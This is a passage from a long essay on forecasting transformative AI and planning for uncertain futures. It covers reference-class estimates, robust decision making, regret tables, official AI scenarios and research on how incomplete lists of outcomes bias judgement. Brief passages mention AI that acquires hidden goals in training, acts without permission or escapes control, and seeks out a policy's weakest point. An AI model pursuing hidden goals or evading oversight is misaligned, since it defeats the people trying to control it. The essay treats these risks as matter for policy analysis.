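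Davidson therefore replaced the 1 in 2 with a smaller number, and 1 in 300 was his central choice. This is like adding one imaginary success and 299 imaginary failures. After n real failures, the chance for the next year is

1 ÷ (300 + n).

With 64 failures, that is 1 in 364, or about 0.27 percent. Other starting values give quite different results:

| Chance in the first year | Chance in the next year, after 64 failures | Chance by 2036 |
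|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.61% | 9% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.27% | 4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.09% | 1% |

Sixty-four years of failure lowered the central estimate only from 0.33 to 0.27 percent, so the estimate depends almost entirely on its starting value. Davidson chose that value by judgement, using several reference classes. One was ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and another was developments that transformed work and society. He also tried measuring trials in computing power instead of years. Because computing power was growing so fast, this fit many more trials into the same period and raised the chance by 2036 from 4 to 15 percent. Weighing all his versions, he arrived at 8 percent and found anything from 1 to 18 percent plausible.

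Davidson meant his figures as a starting point for someone who had not yet looked at how close AI was. Much evidence on that question has appeared since 2021, so 0.27 percent should not serve as a forecast for 2027. The calculation is still a useful reply to people who think that decades of failure make success very unlikely, because in this model those decades make it only slightly less likely than it seemed at the outset.

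### Electricity or farming

Robin Hanson, the economist who described a society of copied brains, prefers a much older set of precedents. By his rough estimates, the human population doubled about every quarter of a million years while people lived by hunting. After they took up farming, the human economy doubled about every 900 years, and since the rise of industry it has doubled about every 15 years. Growth became about 250 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between about three weeks and three months.

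People who reason from electrification expect AI to add perhaps a few percentage points to growth after a long wait, while those who reason from Hanson's jumps think the economy could double several times in a year. They agree on the facts about electricity, but Hanson's scale groups steam, electricity and computers into a single industrial era with a fairly steady growth rate.

Hanson has only two jumps in growth to work with, and estimates of prehistoric populations are little more than informed guesses. He also picked his cases because growth jumped. A fair reference class for AI would have to include important inventions that might have caused a jump but didn't, such as writing, printing and the compass. His series is better evidence that enormous jumps are possible than that AI will cause one.

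People who compare AI with ordinary inventions still have to choose which ones. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) considers the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. The light bulb raised growth only while it was spreading. Once everybody had one, output was permanently higher but grew no faster than before. The dynamo and the microscope had more lasting effects, the dynamo because it kept leading to other inventions and the microscope because it made research more productive. If AI is mostly like a microscope, its effect on growth could last much longer than one would expect from sales of AI products.

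### A technology that does research on itself

People chose what to examine with microscopes, and people worked out how to build better dynamos. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up the work. With enough computing power, this could lead to a system that designs its own successor without human help, though Anthropic says this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. Every earlier technology was improved by human researchers, whose numbers grew slowly. If AI removes that limit, the history of those technologies may be a poor guide to how fast AI will improve.

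The blogger oliviahelens adds in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that a gradual impact would not show that AI belongs with earlier technologies. This seems right. *AI 2027* also begins with unreliable agents and a mostly familiar economy, so both sides expected a slow start.

Kapoor and Narayanan reply that AI development has relied heavily on AI for years. They expect automation to keep increasing gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. They also think their conclusion would hold even if research became arbitrarily fast, because the results would still have to pass through the slower stages.

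This reply works better for hospitals than for AI companies. A factory owner had to buy a dynamo from somebody else and then put up a new building. An AI developer is the first user of its own systems, works mostly with software, and can change its procedures in a week. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan himself says that his own community has had to adapt first, because AI is advancing so quickly in software engineering and AI research. Diffusion may therefore be fastest inside AI companies, where self-improvement would take place.

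An AI system could also have large effects without organisations changing how they work. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves wrote in May 2026 that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They base their view of such dangers on a separate argument, that defenders can benefit from AI at least as much as attackers and that society can make itself harder to damage. Electrification is therefore good evidence about jobs and productivity, but it provides almost no evidence about cyberattacks or an AI system that acts without permission.

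### What people mean by the "outside view"

Kahneman called reasoning from similar past cases the outside view, and reasoning from the details of one case the inside view. In a 2021 post called *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people who argue about AI had also come to use "outside view" for extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He did not object to using reference classes. But research on forecasting supports the original method, and he thought people were wrongly extending that credibility to the others. He suggested that they drop the phrase and say which method they are using.

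A defender of the broader usage could reply that these methods have something important in common, since none of them needs a detailed story about how AI will develop. People who rely on such stories are often overconfident, as Kahneman's team was. But rejecting whatever sounds strange doesn't need a detailed story either, and in 2020 it would have ruled out an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis within the decade.

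Naming the method also makes it easier to see how an argument could fail, whereas an appeal to "the outside view" alone gives critics nothing to check. The comparison with electrification fails if AI can be useful without a slow reorganisation. Hanson's argument fails if two jumps are a coincidence, and Davidson's estimate fails if 1 in 300 was a bad guess.

A forecaster can use more than one reference class. She might give a 90 percent probability to AI spreading like electricity and 10 percent to another of Hanson's jumps. She should then plan for both the likely slow change and the unlikely, extremely fast one. She should not average them into an economy that doubles every few years, because neither class contains one.

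## The view that one should prepare for many futures instead of predicting one

A government can ask which policies would work tolerably well whether AI spreads like electricity or sets off another of Hanson's jumps. Many planners think this is a better place to start than trying to predict which will happen. People whose forecasts differ by decades may still agree that a ministry needs staff who can test an AI model, and they can act on that agreement long before anyone knows whose forecast was right.

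Planners call a policy robust if it does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of futures. The best policy for the most likely future often isn't robust, because it may do very badly in other futures.

### How robust decision making works

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, RAND analysts Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) turned this idea into robust decision making, a procedure for deeply uncertain problems. They thought any small number of stories about the long-term future was bound to be wrong, so they had a computer generate hundreds to millions of them. Lempert (2019) explains in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* that the aim is to use computation to make better decisions, not better predictions.

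Suppose a government wants to know how often to inspect the most capable AI models. Its analysts list the policies it could adopt, the things it can't control (such as the speed of progress), and the standards for judging the results (such as harm prevented and money spent). Then they write down how these are connected. For instance, if inspectors come once a year, a dangerous ability that appears at a random moment goes unnoticed for six months on average. In that time, models improve by half a doubling if capabilities double every year, but by three doublings if they double every two months.

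Five uncertain factors with ten possible values each give 100,000 futures, and the computer runs every policy in all of them. Suppose yearly inspection does badly in 12,000 of them. The analysts look for what those futures have in common, and might find that nearly all combine fast progress with developers who keep their own test results secret. They could then add a rule requiring developers to call in the inspectors whenever a model passes a certain score, run the new policy through the same futures, and look for new failures. They would also choose a signal for the government to switch to monthly inspections, such as a doubling time below four months.

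Lempert and colleagues wanted people and computers to do different parts of this work. People are good at noticing patterns and thinking of new policies, but they easily talk themselves into things that are false. A computer can search all 100,000 futures for one in which the policy that the designers favor would fail.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated the method on environmental policy for the twenty-first century. They first tried fixed policies, from staying the course to a crash effort, and none did well in every future. A flexible policy did better. It set environmental targets ten years ahead and adjusted the measures every year to meet them, unless the cost rose too high. *Shaping the Future* (Popper, Lempert and Bankes, 2005) calls this limit a safety valve. The policy held up under four different views of what makes a future desirable. RAND colleagues, standing in for the interested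 parties, then invented surprises for the analysts to add to the model. The policy still failed in a few futures, and Lempert and colleagues described these so that decision-makers could see which futures they would be betting against by adopting it.

*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends the same kind of testing for AI companies' safety policies. It argues that these policies control what a single company releases well but adapt poorly to events elsewhere.

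### The policy with the least regret

Analysts often compare policies by their regret, which is how much worse a policy does in a given future than the best available policy for that future. A cautious planner can choose the policy whose largest regret across the futures considered is smallest.

Suppose a government can build a full inspection system now, wait until AI has done obvious harm, or act in stages, starting with a small team and expanding it when models fail a warning test. The table gives the loss from each policy in three futures, in billions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

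| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Stalled progress | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 2 (0) | 5 (2) | 8 (8) | 8 |
| Wait | 10 (8) | 4 (1) | 0 (0) | 8 |
| Act in stages | 5 (3) | 3 (0) | 3 (3) | 3 |

Acting early wastes a lot of money if progress stalls, and waiting does great harm if progress is fast. Acting in stages is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but it does almost as well as the best policy in the other two, so it is clearly the best choice overall.

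Adding a future that nobody listed, in which dangerous models pass the warning test, changes the recommendation even though none of the original numbers was wrong. In this future the small team never expands, so acting in stages loses 12, the same as waiting, while acting early loses only 3. The regrets are 9 for staging, 9 for waiting and 0 for acting early. Staging's greatest regret rises from 3 to 9, so acting early, whose greatest regret is 8, becomes the recommended choice.

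The rule also ignores probability. In the larger table, it favors acting early even if the warning test has only a one-in-a-million chance of failing. A planner who wanted the lowest average loss, and thought the three original futures equally likely, would prefer staging unless the test's chance of failing was above about 13 percent. This threshold is useful because people who can't agree on an exact probability may still agree on whether it is above 13 percent.

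Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the recommendation. Suppose a minister proposes closing the government's AI testing institute and selling the building, which would gain 2 if progress stalls and lose 20 in every other future. This would be the best policy if progress stalls, so the regret from acting early in that future would rise from 8 to 10, and acting early would drop from first to last among the original three policies. Regret is therefore more useful for finding where a policy is weak than for making the final choice.

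### What RAND recommends for AI

In their April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments use AI forecasts to build scenarios and stop trying to find the one right date for the arrival of general AI. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would matter a great deal. Sarma and colleagues would treat the early arrival of general AI the same way. They also think officials have underused forecasts because officials can't tell from a 20 percent chance of some event whether anything they do would change it. They would ask forecasters conditional questions, such as how the date would change if governments invested more or reached an agreement.

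Their triggers for rethinking a plan include the automation of AI research and an AI system completing a software project of several weeks on its own. The evidence that should prompt action depends on the policy. Security measures should respond to what a model can do, since a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before it goes on sale. Help for workers can respond to actual job losses, but governments need years to pass the laws and build the programmes, so they have to start beforehand.

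Sarma and colleagues warn against making such triggers automatic, because people dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. The warning is reasonable, but it weakens the recommendation, because a government could then put off reconsidering its plan, and this history suggests that it often would.

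They weigh the risks of preparing and of waiting more evenly than the usual argument does. If powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments are unprepared, the harm could be severe. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will have trained experts and built testing facilities early, but both will still be useful. Precaution also has drawbacks that are easy to miss. Badly designed rules favour large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the inventions that precaution discouraged people from attempting. Taken to extremes, the argument from catastrophe would justify almost any spending on safety.

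Sarma and colleagues respond by recommending investments that are useful across scenarios, such as technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate models, ways to track progress, and forums where countries can coordinate. These are hard to object to, and they do well in every future largely because they are fairly cheap. The approach helps much less with a choice such as whether to delay a valuable model for a year.

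### Two official sets of scenarios

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives departments five futures to test their policies against. In the mildest, Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI does little for economic growth. In Take-Off, AI outperforms human experts at almost all cognitive tasks from 2029. It has picked up hidden goals in training, and an arms race has led people to put it in charge of critical systems anyway.

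For the first edition, officials took five uncertainties and gave each two extreme values, which made 32 combinations. They removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and a group of experts voted for the final five. The new edition uses the same method but has six uncertainties, including capability, security and adoption, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Departments see five of the 15,625 possible combinations.

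The scenarios deliberately leave out anything the British government might do, which makes sense for testing policies, since a department can add its own and see what changes. They also have no probabilities attached, so a department can't use them to decide how much of its budget to spend on preparing for each. They generally assume that more capable AI will be more widely used, though the Government Office for Science acknowledges that laws, costs or public distrust could prevent this.

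The five scenarios also leave out superhuman AI that reliably does what its owners want. Take-Off is the only one in which AI surpasses human experts at nearly everything, and it has the lowest possible score for security. A department that used only these scenarios might prepare for a disobedient superintelligence without considering what a few people could do with one they controlled.

In the OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They too assign no probabilities, and they say their scenarios don't cover every plausible path. The nine experts they interviewed mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but all thought a wide range of outcomes plausible.

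Hobbs and colleagues rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, with 5 meaning roughly human level. Superintelligence appears only as a "speculative" variant of the fastest scenario, with a score of "more than 5" on seven of the nine. The scale can't distinguish a system slightly better than people from one vastly better, and the variant doesn't describe what a world with either would be like.

Such sets of scenarios also go out of date quickly. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, and in their slowest scenario AI stays at about that year's level until 2030. The mathematical results of 2026 have already ruled this out, so a policy designed for the AI of 2025 no longer fits any future. Progress could still stall later, and they mention a possible plateau after 2027.

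### Whether scenario planning helps organisations

Organisations have used scenarios for more than half a century, yet there is little good evidence that doing so improves their decisions. Frith and Tapinos (2020), in *Opening the ‘black box’ of scenario planning through realist synthesis*, report that most of the literature explains how to do scenario planning and asserts that it works, but rarely shows how any part of the process improves the result. *Scenario planning as organizational intervention* calls the research "Populist Science" because it is highly relevant to practice but not very rigorous. Many accounts are by practitioners describing their own projects, as Wack did with Shell.

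There are many reviews of research on scenario planning. *Scenario Planning in Organization*, a survey of recent research, cites a 2023 review of other reviews by Cordova-Pozo and Rouwette. The European Environment Agency examined 52 pieces of research on scenarios in public policy and found a shortage of work on their influence. It noted that even well-made scenarios can fail to affect policy if they lack support from the right people or have no firm place in the organisation meant to use them.

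Comparing organisations wouldn't show whether scenarios help, because if companies that use them earn higher profits, the reason may be that profitable companies can afford planning departments. A better test would randomly assign half of a group of managers to work with scenarios and the other half to spend the same time on ordinary planning, then give them all the same decision to make. *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science* argues that evidence of effectiveness is needed more urgently since the coronavirus pandemic. In one of the few experiments, published in 2013, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning made management students less influenced by how a problem was framed. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a ministry would choose better policies or act on them.

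According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), research is also mixed on whether scenario planning counters two other biases, tunnel vision and anchoring. A government that adopts scenario planning for AI is therefore relying mainly on the reasoning behind the method.

The case for stress-testing is somewhat stronger, because people can check some of its findings immediately. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) tested universities' published policies against increasingly capable AI and looked for the point where they stopped producing an accountable decision. In 50 cases the problem was a gap in authority. Those policies all named someone responsible, but only in general terms and without adequate criteria or procedures for deciding. Sensible staff might manage anyway, but a university can see the gap in its own documents and fix it without waiting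 for a trial.

### Futures that are missing from the list

A policy can be robust only against the futures that somebody tested. In the regret example, one missing column was enough to reverse the recommendation. Running 100,000 futures doesn't remove the problem, because if the model contains no way for a warning test to fail, the test will work in every one of them.

Lempert and colleagues partly anticipated this. They expected the computer to generate only a future close enough to the real one for choosing a policy. A plan for keeping hospitals running during a cyberattack will probably also help during a power cut that nobody thought of. This reply works well where different causes lead to similar problems, but less well if superhuman AI creates a new kind of problem, because then nobody can say which of the listed futures is close. The invented surprises help, but they come from people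 who may share the analysts' blind spots.

Computers can also lengthen the list. Abdelwahed and colleagues built a program that works out every outcome its events can lead to within a set number of steps. They gave it six countries as relations stood on 1 January 2021, and allowed up to five events. The program's scenarios put five of the 15 pairs of countries at war, including all three pairs that went to war over the next five years. Five pairs drawn at random would include all three only about 2 percent of the time. But the researchers wrote the rules after the wars had begun, and bad relations in 2021 already strongly suggested which countries might fight. In a second study, on shipping, the program's scenarios included the blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024. Such a program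 finds combinations of events that people would overlook, but only if somebody has described those events to it.

Superhuman AI adds a difficulty that environmental planners didn't face. Robust decision making treats the uncertain factors as outside anyone's control, like the weather, but a capable AI system with its own aims might look for a policy's weakest point. A policy that works in 99.9 percent of 100,000 futures still fails in 100 of them, and its success rate means almost nothing if the system could steer events towards one of those 100. Planners can respond by giving much more weight to a policy's worst results and by asking a person or another AI system to play the attacker. Neither measure protects them from a strategy that the attacker in the exercise couldn't have thought of.

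Another reply is that some preparations don't depend on knowing the danger. Trained staff, spare money and the legal power to act quickly would be useful in many emergencies that no one has imagined. This seems right, though these resources help only if people notice the emergency while they can still do something about it.

### When there is no time to adapt

Changing course under a policy takes time. Suppose a government takes three months to confirm that a trigger has been met, six to agree on a response, and twelve to hire and train the inspectors. The response arrives after 21 months, when the roughly one-year path to superintelligence in *AI 2027* would be over. Even writing scenarios can take more than a year. British officials developed their first set in 2023 and published it in April 2025.

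Sarma and colleagues concede that under the shortest credible timelines, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time. They conclude that governments should begin at once, starting with the measures that take the least time.

A government can also do the slow parts before the trigger, passing the law and training the inspectors now and leaving only the decision to use them for later. This would make acting in stages more expensive, but the regret example suggests that some extra expense would be acceptable. If preparation added 2 to the loss from staging in each of the three original futures, staging's greatest regret would rise from 3 to 5, still well below the 8 for either alternative. This calculation leaves out any benefit from the faster response.

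Preparation doesn't help if the first clear warning is the disaster. Changing course works when people can survive their mistakes and learn from them, but they might not get that chance with a system that has already escaped their control. Sarma and colleagues say that policy on dangerous capabilities should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. This means acting early on security while responding more gradually to changes in the job market.

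This brings back some of the disagreement the approach was supposed to avoid. A year's halt to training more capable models might be among the best policies in Take-Off and a costly mistake in Augmented Growth, the British scenario in which AI brings an economic boom and remains mostly secure. Testing a halt against both futures would show what is at stake, and might reveal a cheaper policy that has some of the same benefits. If it doesn't, the government still has to judge how likely Take-Off is.

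## Whether people notice what a list of futures leaves out

Planners can guard against gaps like the missing column in the regret example by ending a list with a catch-all entry such as "anything else". This helps only if people give the entry roughly the probability it deserves. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied whether people do so, using much simpler problems than superhuman AI.

### The car that would not start

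Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. Six branches covered the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine trouble, and mischief such as vandalism, and a seventh covered all other problems. Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures fell under each branch.

Some students saw the whole tree, and others saw it without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The instructions, reprinted in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), warned everyone that the categories probably didn't cover every possibility. Students with the whole tree gave 7.8 percent to "all other problems" and a total of 39 percent to those three branches. Students who couldn't see the three branches should therefore have given about 46.8 percent to "all other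 problems", but they gave it only 14 percent.

| Who saw the cut tree, and what it lacked | "All other problems" on the full tree | What it should have been on the cut tree | What people gave it | Share of the missing probability that moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
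| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

People gave the rest of the missing probability to the branches they could still see. Students' estimate for the battery, for example, rose from 26 to 43 percent. This tendency to give too little to "anything else" when items disappear from a list is called pruning bias. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did better than the students but still moved less than half of what they should have to "anything else". Only 29 mechanics took part, so the size of their advantage is uncertain.

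In a second study, people who saw a cut tree also thought a car was less likely to fail to start, whatever the cause. This may matter more for AI than the first result. An official who reads a short list of ways AI could cause a disaster may misjudge which is most likely, and may also think a disaster of any kind is less likely.

### Why the missing causes stay out of mind

Laurette Dubé-Rioux and Edward Russo repeated the experiment in 1988 with managers in the hospitality industry, using a tree of reasons for a restaurant's poor profits. The managers showed the same bias, though a smaller one when they had to add their own causes before estimating. This fits the availability explanation, that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A driver thinks of several faults when he reads "ignition" but hardly any when he reads "all other problems."

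Two other explanations are possible. A tree with missing branches may be ambiguous, so that someone who thinks of a faulty spark plug but finds no ignition branch counts it as engine trouble. People may also trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations by varying how credible the tree's source seemed, and by looking separately at which causes people thought of and how they sorted them. Availability and ambiguity both contributed to the bias, but trust did not. Readers of official scenarios might still behave differently, because a government report has more authority than a psychologist's cover story.

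Thinking of more causes can also backfire. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who had to come up with many causes gave less weight to "all other problems" than people who had to come up with a few. They apparently took the difficulty of the longer task as a sign that few causes remained. This happened mainly to people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled. A facilitator who wants a minister to take unlisted outcomes seriously should perhaps ask for two more outcomes rather than twenty, and save the longer exercise for specialists.

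Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed instead that people start by giving every entry on a list an equal share of the probability, and then adjust too little for what they know. *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, by Fox and Rottenstreich, gives an example with two questions about the same event. If the question is whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, people tend to start from two possibilities, yes and no, and so from one half. If the question is which day will be the hottest, and how likely it is to be Sunday, they tend to start from one seventh.

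The effect also appeared when people had some information. Participants read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the applicant's chance of getting a job. The median estimate was 40 percent when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23 percent when it suggested a field of candidates. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated several of these studies with 603 Americans. Most of the findings replicated, though with weaker effects. The results did not consistently support the claim that wording also changes which gambles people choose.

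Fox and Clemen found that the bias decreased with knowledge of the subject, but that even leading experts in decision analysis were prone to it. They argue that the older explanations can't fully account for it. A pull towards equal shares can't fully account for the car experiment either. A cut tree has four entries, so an equal share is 25 percent. This pull could lower "all other problems" from 47 percent to 25 but no further, and all three groups went below 25. People probably both start too close to equal shares and forget what they can't see.

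Starting from equal shares is a particular danger with the two-axis grid, which has four boxes and no catch-all. A group that does this will give about 25 percent to each box, including Rapids, which may be almost empty. The number of good and bad outcomes on a list can also decide the answer. If a report describes five ways for superhuman AI to go badly and one way for it to go well, a reader who starts from equal shares begins with a five in six chance that it goes badly. Researchers can check for this by asking some people only how likely AI is to go badly, asking others how likely each of the six outcomes is, and comparing the total probability each group gives to AI going badly. A large difference means that the layout of the list strongly affects people's answers.

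### Faults that the experimenters knew about

The car experiment shows that people's estimates depend on which branches they see. It can't show that the full tree gave better estimates, because the "correct" figures came from other participants rather than from garage records. People who saw "mischief" listed may have overestimated how often vandalism was the cause.

A more serious limitation for reasoning about superhuman AI is that the experimenters knew what was missing because they had removed it. Most participants had also heard of the missing faults, such as ignition trouble, and could have remembered them. Nobody has a full tree for superhuman AI. The experiments therefore measure how badly people neglect things they could have thought of, but don't show how much probability to leave for things they couldn't. People who overlook familiar faults seem unlikely to do better with unfamiliar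 ones. However, everybody knows that superhuman AI would be new, and that might make them more cautious about a list of its dangers than about a list of car faults, which these experiments don't test.

Accidents provide some evidence about unintended omissions. Slovic and colleagues describe a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The plant's designers meant its five emergency systems for cooling the reactor core to be independent, but the systems' electrical cables weren't kept apart, and one fire damaged all five. If each system alone fails one time in a hundred and the failures are independent, all five fail together one time in ten billion. If there is also a one in ten thousand chance of a fire that disables them all, the true risk is about a million times higher. An estimate that left out the fire would then be far too low, even if its failure rate for each system were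 correct.

Experience can limit imagination in the same way. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treated the worst recent flood as the worst that could happen. He blamed an inability to "conceptualize floods that have never occurred". Yet these people had the concept of a larger flood, which is just a flood with more water. Some outcomes of superhuman AI may be harder to imagine than a larger flood.

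### When a longer list goes too far

Listing more outcomes in more detail, the obvious remedy, can cause the opposite error. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch of the tree more weight when it was split into two, even though nothing about the cars had changed.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained such results in 1994 with support theory. They proposed that people judge the probability of a *description* of an event, not of the event itself. Each description has some support, s, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability that A is true and not B is then

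P(A, B) = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)].

Breaking a description into parts reminds people of things they had overlooked, so they usually give the parts together more support than the whole. Suppose they give "AI causes a disaster" a support of 2 and "AI causes no disaster" a support of 8. The judged probability of disaster is 2 ÷ 10, or 20 percent. If spelling out cyberattacks, engineered diseases and a loss of control raises the support for disaster to 4, the probability rises to 4 ÷ 12, or 33 percent, even though the reader has learned nothing new about AI.

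In one of their studies, Stanford students estimated what share of American deaths had different causes. One group put natural causes at 58 percent. Another group estimated heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and those estimates added up to 73 percent. The true figure was about 92 percent, so breaking the category into parts made the estimate more accurate. But separating unnatural causes into accidents, homicide and others raised the total from 32 to 53 percent, further from the true figure of about 8 percent. Listing the parts raises an estimate whether it was too low or too high.

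A longer list of futures therefore does not necessarily give better probabilities. A fair comparison covers both sides in equal detail, so a report that describes six kinds of AI disaster should also describe several ways of avoiding one, such as good safety research, a slowdown in progress or an agreement between governments.

Detail can mislead people even when there is only one story. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in 1983 with professional forecasters at a conference. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate was 0.14 percent for the suspension alone and 0.47 percent for the invasion and suspension together. But the combination can't be more likely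 than the suspension alone, because relations are suspended in every future where both happen. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

The invasion of Poland makes the story better by giving a reason for the break in relations. Scenario writers are supposed to give reasons, so a good scenario tends to seem more likely than it is, even though each added step makes it less likely. A forecaster who hadn't thought of an invasion might reasonably raise their estimate for a suspension of relations after hearing of that possibility. But their estimate for a suspension, with or without an invasion, must then be at least as high as their estimate for both together.

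*Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter by the CIA veteran Richards Heuer, adds that people find a scenario more likely the better it fits their experience, because they can imagine it more easily. Heuer thought this affected busy policymakers more than analysts, who have time to go through the evidence. For superhuman AI, this bias would make stories about hackers, arms races and unemployment seem more likely than anything really strange. Publicity can also make a remote danger easy to imagine. Slovic and colleagues recall how biologists in the 1970s openly discussed the hypothetical risks of combining DNA from different organisms, and regretted it when much of the public debate treated the risks as real.

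### Experts who imagined too many futures

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes looking for these effects in scenario exercises with experts. In one exercise, specialists on Canada gave probabilities for broad outcomes, such as the country staying together or Quebec leaving. They then worked through more specific ways each could happen and gave probabilities again. The outcomes were mutually exclusive, so the probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but after the exercise they added up to far more.

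Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. Foxes were generally better forecasters, but the scenarios misled them more. They were good at seeing how each future could happen, so they judged too many of them likely. The exercise also led experts to assign more probability to dramatic change, which made their forecasts less accurate, since Canada stayed together.

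Rescaling the numbers fixes only part of this. Suppose an expert begins with 70 percent for a united Canada and 30 percent for a break-up. After the exercise, she gives 60 percent to a united Canada and 30 percent to each of three kinds of break-up, which adds up to 150 percent. Dividing everything by 1.5 brings the total back to 100 percent and puts a united Canada at 40 percent. Her estimate has fallen by 30 points, although she has learned nothing new about Canada.

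Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and their colleagues later compared scenario training with probability training in their Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast world events in a tournament run by an American intelligence agency. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to one kind of training or to neither. Scenario training taught people to think of more futures and use decision trees, and warned them about probabilities that add up to more than 100 percent. Probability training taught them to start from reference classes, average different estimates and watch for common biases, and it improved accuracy more than scenario training did.

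This is the best evidence of its kind, because people were assigned to groups at random and their forecasts were scored against what happened. But the organisers wrote the questions, and usually the possible answers too. A typical question might be whether a certain leader would leave office by a certain date. Scenario training is mainly meant to teach people to notice outcomes that are missing from a list, and nobody could score points for doing that. The results suggest that a government with a fixed question about AI should train its staff in probability, but they are little evidence about how it should choose its questions.

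A planning team could use scenarios to find outcomes, then ask people who took no part in writing the stories to judge how likely each outcome is, with all the outcomes described at equal length. These people would be less attached to the plots, but they would still have to decide how much probability to leave for "anything else".

### What makes a list longer

Dubé-Rioux and Russo's remedy, asking people for causes of their own, takes little effort and seems worth using. Experiments since the 1950s have found that people who list ideas alone and then combine them produce more ideas than the same number of people talking together, partly because only one person in a conversation can speak at a time. Role-play also helps, by having someone else make the other side's decisions.

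A larger group helps most when its members overlook different things. Suppose each of five planners has a 60 percent chance of missing a certain outcome. If their chances of missing it are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.6⁵, or about 8 percent. If they all went to the same universities and read the same scenarios, that chance could be close to 60 percent, and adding five more people like them would hardly help. A group planning for AI would probably gain more from a nurse, a fraud investigator or a union official than from another AI researcher, though somebody would have to explain what the systems can do.

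AI can now produce a hundred candidate futures in a minute, but they may be much alike. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who could get story ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated more highly, but the stories were also more alike. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch found that year that a model's product ideas were less varied than a group of people's, but that telling the model to work in steps and make its ideas more different nearly closed the gap. Both experiments used models that are now long out of date. However, Dong and Yakura still conclude in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) that models can neither simulate nor sustain the creativity a group gets from its members' differences.

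Recent models have found things that people missed, such as the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, but nobody can check a proposed future as quickly as a counterexample. For now, it seems sensible for people to write their own lists first and then ask several different models what is missing. A planner who starts with a model's list risks overlooking what it leaves out, as the students did with the cut tree.

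### A program that lists every outcome it can reach

Polyscene, the program that Abdelwahed and colleagues tested on wars and shipping, avoids some of these problems because it does not select futures by how familiar or likely they seem. For the study of wars, the researchers described 65 kinds of event, such as threats, sanctions and attacks, and the conditions each requires. The program used a week of news to establish the six countries' situation, then searched for chains of up to five events.

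The program rejects a chain of events if it contradicts itself, affects nothing the user cares about, has a country acting for no reason of its own, or ends as the user already expected. From the rest, it keeps one story for each set of wars. With fifteen pairs of countries that could be at war, there are 32,768 possible combinations, and the program found a route to eight of them. Allowing seven events instead of five raised the number only to 11.

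The earlier success, in which all three pairs that went to war appeared somewhere in the set, looks less impressive because the stories miss two of the three overlaps between those wars. For example, Russia and Ukraine were fighting while Iran and Israel exchanged strikes, but no story contains both wars. Abdelwahed and colleagues also counted any exchange of strikes as a war, even if it lasted two days.

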